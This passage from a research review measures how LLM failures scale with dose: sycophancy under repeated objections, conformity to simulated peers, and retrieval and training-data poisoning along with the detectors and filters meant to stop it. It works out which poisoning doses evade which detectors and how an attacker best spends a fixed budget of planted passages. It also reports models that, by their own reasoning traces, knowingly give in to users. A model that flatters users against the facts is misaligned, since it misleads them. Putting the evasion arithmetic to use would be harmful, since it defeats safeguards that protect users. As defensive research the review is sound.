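These rates are not directly comparable with collapse rates, because most of the items were borderline and some of the original verdicts were wrong. Even so, more than half of the changes under scripted pressure, and 70% of those under the adaptive persuader, moved away from the correct label.

### Does the model change its mind?

Tang and colleagues examined the models that show a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its reply, and found that the correct fact was often still in the trace when a model gave in. On false presuppositions, this was true in 83% of cases for both DeepSeek and Gemini, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On unethical queries, the figures were 84%, 87% and 65%. If each objection had made the false claim a little more convincing, the correct answer should have gradually faded from the model's reasoning. In the conversation about traffic lights,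 DeepSeek held its position until turn 12. In its trace, it then called agreeing with the user a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

Most collapses therefore look more like giving in than being persuaded. This evidence is limited, because a model that had changed its mind might also mention its old answer in order to reject it, and Claude and Gemini did not produce a trace at every turn. Even if models are giving in, each objection is not necessarily an independent chance of failure. Gemini's failure rate per objection doubled after turn 5, either because the pressure built up or because the simulated user improved its objections as it read more replies.

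Emotional appeals may weaken a model's position more than arguments do. In the same experiment, the model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20% of turns with an argument and 22% with plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so these figures show only a correlation.

### Stronger objections as a second dose

An experimenter can also make a single objection stronger instead of adding more objections. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, does this in four levels, starting with a plain objection and adding in turn a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. *FIGS* (2026) points out that every test is a single rebuttal, so SycEval does not measure what happens when a user escalates within one conversation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes how SycEval delivers each level both before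 and after the model has answered, which makes eight rebuttals per question.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reran the ladder on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the follow rate, the share of replies that match what the user asserted. The follow rate rose at every level, but it includes both harmful changes and corrections because the user was sometimes right.

| Strength | Follow rate | Part that gave up a correct answer | Part that corrected a wrong one |
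|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objection | 58.9% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| Claim of expertise | 61.6% | 35.8% | 25.8% |
| Justification | 78.4% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Citation | 83.3% | 41.7% | 41.6% |

The plain objection caused 79% as much harm as the strongest objection. Corrections accounted for nearly two thirds of the rise in the follow rate.

The largest step, between the second and third levels, may reflect a change in the objection's content as well as its strength. At the two lower levels, a user who objects after the model has answered says only that the answer is wrong. From the third level on, the user also names the answer they want. Gupta and colleagues tested this by adding a named answer and changing nothing else. This raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the task format and the level. Where SycEval's own objection already named an answer, adding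 one made little difference. A curve drawn against the four levels therefore combines at least two doses, the strength of the pressure and the information about which answer to give.

The same flaw affects SycEval's comparison of timing. SycEval reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the answer, but the early objection always named an answer and the later one often did not. When both objections named an answer, the result reversed in three of five tests. Gupta and colleagues also found a smaller problem with the instruction to reply concisely. Moving it from the objection to the original question lowered Llama's follow rate by 5 points and left Qwen3-4B's unchanged. They tested only small models, so the size of these effects in leading models is unknown.

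Huang and Zhang found a similar difficulty in frontier models. They tested eleven models with nine kinds of reply, and the effect did not rise steadily with how confident the user sounded. The models that gave way to a stated opinion often differed from those that gave way to a bare dispute. Compared with the control, GPT-5-mini changed its moral judgements 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a hedged dispute.

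An objection that is stronger at first does not necessarily stay stronger. In *Jagged Judges*, mild doubt expressed once changed fewer yes/no verdicts than a single counterargument, but after ten repetitions it had changed slightly more. Rotating through all four scripted types of objection changed 37% of verdicts in ten challenges, compared with 44% for repeating the strongest type. In that strongest script, one user reports that several reviewers disagree, which is a different kind of pressure from hearing from the reviewers themselves.

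How firmly the model holds its answer can matter more than either dose. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral questions repeatedly, without pressure, to find the ones on which its answers were divided. A single opposing opinion changed Claude Sonnet 5's judgement by 26 percentage points on average. The change was 92 points on the ten questions where its answers were most divided and 18 points on questions it had always answered the same way. Even for the same model, then, the first objection can do nearly all the possible harm on some questions, while later objections can do most of it on others.

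## Does a larger group of wrong voices add pressure?

A larger group adds pressure, but only up to about three voices for people and about five for current language models. The first voice often adds less pressure than the second, so the first exposure can do little even when the curve flattens early.

In a classic experiment described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. Without any pressure, people make mistakes in matching such lines less than 1% of the time.

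| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

This curve is S-shaped. The first opponent added about 3 percentage points, the second 10 and the third 18. Three opponents produced about 85% of the largest effect of any group, while one produced less than a tenth of it.

The opponents' effects were not independent either. If each opponent had a separate 3.6% chance of swaying the student, three would have produced errors 10% of the time, a third of the actual rate, and fifteen would have produced errors 42% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 31%. The first few opponents therefore reinforced one another, perhaps because it is much harder to believe that three people are mistaken than that one is.

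The plateau also obscures large differences between people. In the main series, with six to eight opponents, about a quarter of the 123 students never agreed with the majority, and some agreed nearly every time.

### Peers who agree on a missing word

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They replaced the lines with ten sentences, each missing a word. One sentence said that a soup looked plain but was surprisingly ____.

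Each model first filled each blank 100 times to identify its likely answers. It then answered multiple-choice questions that each offered two words, usually its most frequent answer and an alternative, plus two unrelated fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 "other participants". These participants were invented, and all gave whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often when alone.

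The response is the conformity shift, the rise in how often the model chose the group's word. The table gives the average shift, in percentage points, when one of the two words was the model's favourite, calculated from the results for each question.

| The alternative word | 1 peer | 2 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the model had often written itself | 22 | 38 | 47 | 49 |
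| Never written, nearly the same meaning | 8 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Never written, partly similar meaning | 5 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Never written, very different meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the group from five peers to ten changed every average by less than 3 points. One peer had 45% of the effect of ten when the model had often written the word itself, and 20% to 27% when it had never written a word of similar meaning. These shares are above the 10% expected if every peer added the same amount, but in the latter case the second peer added at least about twice as much as the first.

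Even the 45% depends heavily on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which shifted by 49 points with one peer and 73 with ten. Without that model, the averages in the top row are 14, 33, 41 and 42 points, so the second peer again adds more than the first. The average across the other five models therefore follows an S-shaped curve for all three kinds of word that had any effect.

Responses to single questions often shift more abruptly than the averages. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but did so 9% of the time with one peer and 99% of the time with two.

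Adding more voices occasionally reduced their effect. For a sentence about a calm surgeon, the same model chose "collected" over "composed" 13% of the time with two peers, 60% with five and 10% with ten. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group's choice. It described an art gallery as "deserted" 43% of the time when alone, but 2% of the time after five peers had chosen that word. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do not explain these reversals.

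A view can be both spectacular and breathtaking, so most of these shifts are not errors. They show how strongly a group influences a model rather than how much harm the group does. The closest thing to an error would be choosing a word with a very different meaning, such as "disgusting" for the soup, and no group size moved any model towards those words when its favourite was available. Asch's students were less consistent, as some of them still followed the majority when the two lines differed by seven inches.

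### Plausibility as a gate

Apparently, a group can shift a model's choice between answers the model treats as plausible, but adding members cannot make it accept an implausible one. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found a similar contrast in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, which used reasoning questions with a set answer. When six peers gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 34% at choosing which film a person would like, but only from 99.7% to 99.0% on puzzles about when someone was free during the day.

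This gate does not require a separate mechanism. Suppose that each peer multiplies the odds of the group's answer by 4.5, whatever those odds are at the start. (Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening.)

| Chance when alone | With 1 peer | With 2 peers | With 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | almost 100% |
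| 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 97% |

The same push raises the first answer by 33 points, the second by 3 and the third by almost nothing. The shape of the curve also depends on where the answer starts. The first peer adds slightly more than the second for the answer that starts at 20%, while the second adds about four times as much as the first for the answer that starts at 1%. In the measured averages, too, the second peer mattered relatively more for words that the models had never written.

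The illustration fails in the last column, where ten equal pushes make even the least likely answer almost certain. Ten peers had no measurable effect on the words with very different meanings, so the push itself must level off as the group grows, at least for those words. This would also explain why the average for words of similar meaning stopped near 30 points, even though it had plenty of room to rise.

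Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone who wanted to move a model a long way could use a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They did not test such a series.

### More voices or more rounds

Weng and colleagues varied a second dose, the number of earlier rounds in which the model had seen the same peers answer other questions. They used 3,299 questions and six peers. In the "Trust" test, the peers were right in every earlier round and then all gave the same wrong answer. In the "Doubt" test, they were wrong in every earlier round and then right, so the model failed if it rejected their answer.

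The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong in the test. The "no earlier rounds" column comes from separate tests without history. For "Doubt", it is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and test | No earlier rounds | One | Five | First round's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Trust | 24.4% | 37.7% | 37.9% | 99% |
| Llama3-70B, Trust | 14.7% | 33.9% | 44.4% | 65% |
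| GPT-4o, Doubt | about 3% | 17.8% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Llama3-70B, Doubt | about 12% | 62.7% | 69.9% | 88% |

The first round produced most of the effect in all four cases. Early saturation was much stronger here than in the tests that varied the number of peers. However, the rounds may do more than build trust or distrust. In the sample prompt for the "Doubt" test, the history includes answers attributed to the model, all of which contradict the group. A model that rejects the group in the last round may partly be continuing that pattern, as models do in many-shot prompting.

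Majority size had a larger effect over the range tested. When the majority shrank from six to three, Llama3-70B's conformity rate in the "Doubt" test fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, and GPT-4o's rate in the "Trust" test fell from 37.9% to 17.3%. The same model's conformity can therefore saturate after one earlier round and still rise sharply when the majority grows from three to six.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat curves between five and ten peers, because the two experiments changed different things. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou kept every group unanimous. Weng and colleagues always used six peers, so a majority of three faced three peers who gave the opposite answer. They were therefore comparing divided groups with a unanimous one. Llama3-70B's conformity rate rose especially sharply when the majority grew from five to six and the last dissenter disappeared, which suggests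 that unanimity mattered more than the extra voice.

Unanimity did not have this effect in every setting. In a test with no earlier rounds, the size of the majority hardly affected Llama3-70B but still had a large effect on Qwen2-72B.

### The effect of one dissenter

A single dissenter can affect people's answers far more than the number of opponents does. Students made about as many errors against six opponents as against seven. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

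Even a dissenter who was wrong reduced the student's errors. Asch planted people who disagreed with both the majority and the student. When the dissenter chose a line closer to the correct length than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter chose a line further off than the majority's, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. So the dissenter helped partly by showing that disagreement was possible.

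In another version, a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials. The students immediately began making errors about as often as those who had faced a unanimous majority throughout. One more wrong voice can therefore have a large effect even on the flat part of the curve, if it comes from the only dissenter changing sides.

Language models do not reliably get the same protection. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, using only questions each model had answered correctly alone. When seven peers then gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 40.8% of the time, and without it the average would be about 11%.

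The researchers then assigned the model and its peers to groups defined by an arbitrary colour, by whether they were AI or human, or by model family. In some tests, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer instead. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group.

| Group of the wrong majority | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from the model's own group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
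|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from the other group made the model more likely to follow the majority's wrong answer, even though the number of wrong voices had fallen from seven to six. A dissenter clearly helped only when the majority came from the other group and the dissenter came from the model's own.

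Weng and colleagues also found cases where a dissenter increased conformity. In the "Trust" test, Llama3.1-405B's conformity rate rose from 15.3% to 29.7% when one of the six peers switched to the correct answer. That peer had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the model had reason to discount its answer. A label from the other group may discredit a dissenter in a similar way, and an objection from a discredited peer might make the majority look more reliable. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

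Earlier studies also disagree about whether a dissenting peer reduces conformity. According to the review by Soffer and colleagues, even a small fraction of correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks in one study. In another, a single correct peer increased it in most of the models tested on multiple-choice questions. In a third, a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, as happens in people.

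Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership. A dissenter from the model's own group still lowered conformity to a majority from the other group, from 5.6% to 3.9%. These were small and mid-sized open models, and the experiment on frontier models had no dissenters, so it is unclear whether one correct peer would protect them.

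The number of voices is also an incomplete measure of dose, because the peers' labels affected how often the models followed them. The models followed seven unanimous wrong peers 4.2% of the time when the peers belonged to the other colour group, and 19.6% of the time when the prompt described them as "safety-aligned". The peers gave the same wrong answers in both cases, and the prompts gave no evidence for either label.

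## What does the shape of the curve mean for threat models and defences?

How much an imperfect filter helps depends on the shape of the curve, which items the filter misses, and how the attacker responds.

### One filter and three curves

Suppose a system retrieves twenty harmful passages and a filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. On average, two get through. Cutting the dose from twenty to two, as in the earlier table of curves, removes 90% of the harm if harm is proportional to dose, but only about 30% if it follows n/(n + 1).

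Calculating harm from the average number of surviving passages slightly understates the benefit. Harm drops more when only one passage or none survives than it rises when more survive than average. Averaged over every possible number of survivors, harm falls by about 40%.

If a single surviving passage is always enough to corrupt the answer, the answer is safe only when the filter catches all twenty. A filter that catches 90% of passages has a 12% chance of doing this (0.9²⁰). A filter that catches 99% has an 82% chance, and reaching a 95% chance would take a filter that catches 99.7%.

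| Curve | Average harm removed by a 90% filter | By a 99% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90% | 99% |
| n/(n + 1) | 40% | 90% |
| One passage always suffices | 12% | 82% |

The last row assumes that every passage the filter misses corrupts the answer. If each passage instead has a chance q of corrupting the answer, a filter that misses a share m of the passages lowers that chance to mq, and twenty passages cause a failure with probability 1 − (1 − mq)²⁰. With q = 0.6, the 90% filter lowers the failure rate from almost 100% to 71%. With q = 0.01, it lowers the rate from 18% to 2%, a cut of nearly 90%.

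The figures also assume that the filter's mistakes are independent. If the twenty passages are near-copies, the filter may catch all of them or miss all of them, so a 90% filter would keep the answer safe 90% of the time. But an attacker who learns what the filter misses can plant only passages of that kind, which makes the filter less effective than it would be if its mistakes were independent.

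Thresholds favour the defender because a filter can stop an attack without removing every poisoned document. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded. A filter that removed 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, a dose that failed in those tests. To get 250 past that filter, the attacker would have to plant 625, or 2,500 if the filter removed 90%.

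A filter is of little use unless it brings the number of poisoned examples below the threshold. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), removing 99% of the poisoned recordings still left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply.

For some kinds of data, even assuming that a filter catches 90% of poisoned examples is optimistic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several filters on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign training examples. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

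### Filtering a long context

Gao and colleagues tested filtering directly, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on all four of their question sets. In one condition, they started with a 131,000-token context of 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and removed only hard distractors, about 20,000 tokens at a time. In the other, they reversed the starting shares and removed only random passages. The last column of the table gives the share of the original hard distractors that had been removed by each step of the first condition, calculated from the published shares.

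| Context length | Hard share, removing hard distractors | Hard share, removing random passages | Hard distractors removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131K | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 110K | 76% | 24% | 20% |
| 89K | 71% | 29% | 40% |
| 69K | 62% | 38% | 59% |
| 47K | 44% | 56% | 80% |
| 27K | 3% | 97% | 99% |

As the context shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both conditions. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mostly by shortening the context, and that removing hard distractors in particular helps only when almost none remain.

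The design leaves a large gap where the curve bends. The hard share falls from 44% to 3% between the last two steps, so the extra benefit could begin anywhere in between. Removing 80% of the hard distractors was no better than removing random text, and removing 99% was better, but the experiment did not test removing 90%, which would leave a hard share of about 29%. At 47,000 tokens, the two conditions also had similar hard shares (44% and 56%), so almost any curve would predict similar accuracy for both. The earlier steps are better evidence of a plateau because the hard shares of the two conditions differed much more.

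The researchers also shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the context shrank, and the three curves largely overlapped. They attribute the gain to the shorter context, but the number of hard distractors also fell, so the gain could come from either or both.

The advice for system designers is the same either way. Gao and colleagues recommend retrieving fewer, more relevant passages, even at the risk of missing some useful ones, because keeping distractors out is easier than removing nearly all of them later.

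Adding clean material is a weaker remedy. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested a system that fetched between 40 and 100 candidate passages, reranked them and passed the best five to the model. With five planted passages, the attack's success rate fell only gradually as the number of candidates grew, and was still 72.8% on HotpotQA with 100 candidates. Fetching more candidates helps little if the planted passages still reach the top five.

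### When more poison is easier or harder to detect

One planted passage is often enough to change an answer, but it may also be the easiest dose to detect. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors based on how strongly each retrieved passage matches the question. One detector measures the gap between these match scores, and the system declines to answer if the gap is suspicious. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about 1% of clean questions.

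| Questions and model | Successes with one planted passage | Caught | Successes with five | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 60 | 59 | 96 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B | 64 | 32 | 92 | 1 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 80 | 78 | 100 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 72 | 38 | 98 | 1 |

A single planted passage presumably stands out because it matches the question much better than the ordinary passages around it. When planted passages fill all five places, they match about equally well, so there is no gap to detect. Detection still collapsed when the researchers changed how the system calculated the scores.

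The detector also changes the shape of the curve. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, it reduces the number of successes that get through from 60 to 1 at a dose of one, but the number stays at 96 at a dose of five. The curve was steepest at the start without the detector and looks like a threshold curve with it. Dahal and Xiong did not test the detector at doses of two, three or four, so the location of the new threshold is unknown.

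Defences that look for groups of similar passages have the opposite weakness, as they can miss a passage planted on its own. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage defence. The first stage sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by similarity and removes a cluster that is suspiciously uniform. A lone planted passage has no near-copies, so this stage leaves it in place by design, to avoid discarding the good passages grouped with it. In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict.

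The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which received five passages per question. The voting defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

| Planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
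| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

When the defence uses only clustering, an attacker does far better by planting one passage than two. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a similar reversal with an attack designed to evade such defences. When the number of planted documents per question rose to 25, TrustRAG removed about half of them, and attack success dropped to 19%. Testing either kind of detector at a single dose could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well it works.

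TrustRAG's second stage blocks most attacks that use a single planted passage, but it relies on the model already knowing something about the subject. Without retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of Natural Questions correctly but only 38% of HotpotQA. With one planted passage and the full defence, attacks still succeeded 9% of the time on Natural Questions and 18% on HotpotQA. The defence would probably work less well on a company's private documents or recent news, where the model has no prior knowledge to compare the passages with.

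Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, and how well it worked against a single planted passage depended on how answers were scored. On HotpotQA, 60 answers contained the attacker's target both with and without the defence, but the number that endorsed the target fell from 35 to 11. With five planted passages, the number containing the target fell from 96 to 32. The defence's effect on clean questions is unclear, because the automatic judge could not decide whether the defended answers were correct in about 70% of cases.

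An easier defence, warning the model about unreliable evidence, backfired in the same tests. With one planted passage, the warning raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

A defence can target the low end of the curve. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which looks for agreement among the retrieved passages, reports consistently low attack success when one of the 8 to 18 retrieved passages is planted.

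### Changing the curve instead of the dose

In the formula Hn/(n + K), a filter lowers n, the dose. Training can instead lower H, the maximum harm, or raise K, the dose that produces half of it. Raising K tenfold has the same effect as removing 90% of the passages. With twenty passages and K = 1, halving H would reduce harm more than either.

RW-Steering, a training method from Wang and colleagues, appears to lower the ceiling. They fine-tuned models to judge each segment of the context before answering, and added examples with up to three bad segments among mostly good ones. They compared this with a filter in which the model labels each segment and a simple rule deletes those labelled bad. The table gives the response quality of Qwen2.

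| Bad segments out of 20 | No defence | Filtering | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 64.7 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

Filtering recovered almost 90% of the loss from one bad segment but only about a sixth of the loss from four. We would expect some drop if the few bad segments that a filter misses cause most of the harm, since a filter is much more likely to catch one segment than all four. But the drop is steeper than independent misses would produce, so the filter may also have become less accurate as the share of bad segments grew.

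The other models do not show this pattern. One bad segment alone did nearly all the harm to Llama-3.2, yet filtering recovered most of the loss even with nineteen. If the filter's misses were independent, it must have caught nearly 99% of the bad segments; otherwise, its misses must have been concentrated in a small share of the questions. For Phi-2, filtering helped more at high doses than at the lowest one. A filter can therefore be useful even when harm plateaus early, provided that it is accurate enough or its misses are concentrated in a few questions.

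With RW-Steering, Qwen2's quality hardly depended on the dose. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 39.8% for their best model, which is large partly because that model scored so low without steering. Averaged over all the doses, the published scores give gains of about 36% for Qwen2, 23% for Phi-2 and 11% for Llama-3.2, and all three scored about 75 or 76 with steering.

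These models had fewer than 3 billion parameters and were trained and tested on the same four categories of bad content. The researchers say that the method handles obvious fake news better than subtle factual errors, and that it may need further tuning for contexts with more than twenty segments. Models fine-tuned on a fixed proportion of bad segments also failed to carry their gains over to other proportions, where they sometimes did worse than models without this training.

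### What an attacker's budget buys

When the curve saturates, an attacker can do more harm by spreading a fixed number of passages across many questions than by concentrating them on a few. Suppose someone can plant 500 passages in a system like the one Dahal and Xiong tested on HotpotQA. Planting five passages for each of 100 questions would put the target in about 96 answers, while planting one for each of 500 questions would put it in about 300. If we count only answers that endorse the target, the figures are 77 and 175.

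The score-gap detector would make groups of five the attacker's better choice, because it would let through about 5 successes from the 500 single passages but all 96 from the groups. The attacker's best result would fall from 300 answers to 96, so each success would take about three times as many passages. On Natural Questions, the detector missed half of the single-passage successes, so the attacker would still do better with single passages.

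When an attack works only above a threshold dose, attackers gain by concentrating their poisoned documents. Splitting 250 documents evenly between five backdoors would give each one 50, well below the dose that failed in the pretraining tests. A threat model for that kind of attack should assess whether anyone can reach the threshold. For planted passages, it should assess how many questions an attacker can target with one passage each.

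Whatever the curve's shape, an attacker facing a filter that removes 90% of planted text must plant ten times as much to deliver the same average dose. How hard that is depends on how much the attack needed without the filter. If one passage is enough, planting 29 gives the attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one past a 90% filter, and a 99% filter raises the number to 299. Writing 29 passages takes little effort, particularly with a language model. Getting 2,500 documents into a training set is harder, because most planted web pages never reach one.

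Defences also slow a system down. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG took about twice as long as an undefended system, and RobustRAG about twelve times as long. Filters also discard good material. When no passages were poisoned, TrustRAG's clustering stage, using the same similarity model on both datasets, kept 88% of passages on Natural Questions but only 67% on MS-MARCO.

### Percentage limits and provenance

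A developer might limit each untrusted source to a small percentage of the training data. When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, this limit protects less as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. The same share of their 13B model's training data would be about 418,000 poisoned documents of the size they used, nearly 1,700 times the 250 that planted a backdoor.

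A limit on the number of documents would fit those results better, but it would not work for every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that gave them a hidden fondness for a subject such as the United Kingdom. The share of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A limit of 3,000 poisoned examples would allow the smaller set and block the larger one, although both did equal harm.

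Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when they told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked or had a different model rewrite every answer. The worked example assumes that harm comes from separate bad items, which a filter can find and delete. In this attack, the influence seems to have been spread over ordinary-looking answers, so removing the most suspicious ones still left an effective dose.

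They recommend checking the data's provenance (where it came from), looking for unusual patterns across the whole dataset and auditing the model after training. A provenance check does not require anyone to recognise a bad document. It can exclude everything from a compromised source at once, so it is more likely than item-by-item filtering to remove every bad document. It can also group documents by who could have changed them, so that an attacker cannot evade a limit simply by using many web pages. But it does not help if the attacker has altered a source that the developer trusts. Draganov and colleagues' audits after training sometimes revealed the attack, but they worked less well when the behaviour appeared only with a trigger.

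### Limits on retries and containment

When the dose is the number of attempts, a retry limit blocks every attempt past the limit, as long as the system can tell who is trying. It helps most where the first attempt rarely works. In the *BrowseSafe++* test of a browser agent with a detector, stopping after one failure would have prevented nearly all of the successes within 64 attempts, while stopping after eight failures would have prevented less than a third.

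A limit on attempts per conversation or per task is easy to evade, since an attacker can open new accounts or apply what worked on one task to the next. The defender should count attempts across everything the same attacker can reach. Limiting retries does not help against a planted passage that works the first time the system reads it.

If one exposure may be enough to cause a failure, a defender should plan for one and limit the harm it can do. A system might need a person's approval before it sends money, or have no access to private files while it reads web pages. It might also keep text from untrusted pages out of its long-term memory, so that one bad page affects one task instead of many. These measures lower the ceiling H, and halving H halves the harm at every dose. They also give the system a chance to recover, as in Tao and Yin's tests, where agents could sometimes correct a single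 false tool output.

Containment works best for actions, because a system can block or reverse them. If the harm is a false answer that a user believes, there may be no later step that can stop it. Showing the sources of each answer would help only if users check them.

### Why high doses are still worth reducing

A filter that does little alone can make the next defence much more effective. If any one of twenty passages is enough to make an answer unsafe, a filter that catches each one with 90% probability makes the answer safe only 12% of the time. Adding a second 90% filter, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises this to 82%. An evaluator who tested each filter separately might reject both.

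The *TrustRAG* experiments show the same effect. With no defence, reducing the number of planted passages from five to one lowered attack success on Natural Questions by 25 percentage points, from 98% to 73%. With RobustRAG's voting, the same reduction lowered it by 56 points, from 83% to 27%. Voting works only while good passages outnumber bad ones, so something else must keep the number of planted passages low.

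Many of the measured curves also keep rising after their steep start. On GPT-3.5-Turbo's programming task, for example, removing most of the faulty code blocks would have recovered most of the loss. A defender who hasn't measured the curve can't know that a partial reduction will be wasted.

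## How should an evaluation measure the curve?

An evaluation should test the same cases with no harmful exposures, with one, and then with roughly twice as many at each step. Many published tests use other designs, which can create a false plateau or hide a real one.

### False plateaus and hidden ones

A score near its maximum has to flatten, even if further exposures could do much more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes this problem in a test of simulated influence campaigns. A variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario, and Anthropic concluded that the test no longer clearly distinguished levels of ability near its risk threshold. Harder cases leave a score more room to rise, as does a finer measure such as the probability of the harmful reply, which can keep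 rising after nearly every answer has failed.

A large first step in dose can make a threshold look like early saturation. This could happen if an experimenter tested two systems at doses of 10, 20 and 40 but skipped 1.

| True curve | Dose 1 (not tested) | Dose 10 | Dose 20 | Dose 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating, n/(n + 1) | 50% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Threshold, n³/(n³ + 5³) | 0.8% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |

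The two systems look almost the same at the tested doses, but a single exposure does about sixty times as much harm in the one with the saturating curve. Testing more cases at doses 10, 20 and 40 would not reveal this difference.

If the context grows with the dose, the extra length can hide a plateau. Suppose the misleading content of the first passage lowers accuracy by 10 points and the content of later passages has no effect, but every passage lowers accuracy by another point because it makes the context longer. Ten passages then lower accuracy by 20 points, with a drop at every step. The first passage appears to do 55% of the harm, although it did all the harm that came from misleading content. Adding ten harmless passages instead would lower accuracy by 10 points, which would show that length caused half the drop.

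Changing the unit of dose can also turn a straight line into a curve. If a context has five good passages and the experimenter adds n misleading ones, the misleading share is n/(n + 5), which is 17% for one, 50% for five and 80% for twenty. Harm that is proportional to this share will follow a saturating curve when plotted against the number of misleading passages. With poisoned training data, plotting shares instead of counts made a threshold look like an immediate jump. An evaluation should report both the count and the share, along with the total amount of text.

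Drop ratios are unreliable when the total loss is small. If accuracy falls by 1 point in the first tenth of the dose and by 4 points overall, the ratio is 0.25. A 3-point measurement error at the first tenth could raise it to 1. An evaluation should always report the total loss in percentage points next to the ratio, and the ratio is not worth calculating if that loss is within the margin of error.

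Readers can also mistake a cumulative failure rate for a per-exposure one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against an older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. On a chart that spaces 1, 10 and 100 evenly, these points form almost a straight line, because each step adds about 29 percentage points. But the first step covers nine more attempts and the second covers ninety, so the average failure rate per attempt fell from about 4% to about 0.6%.

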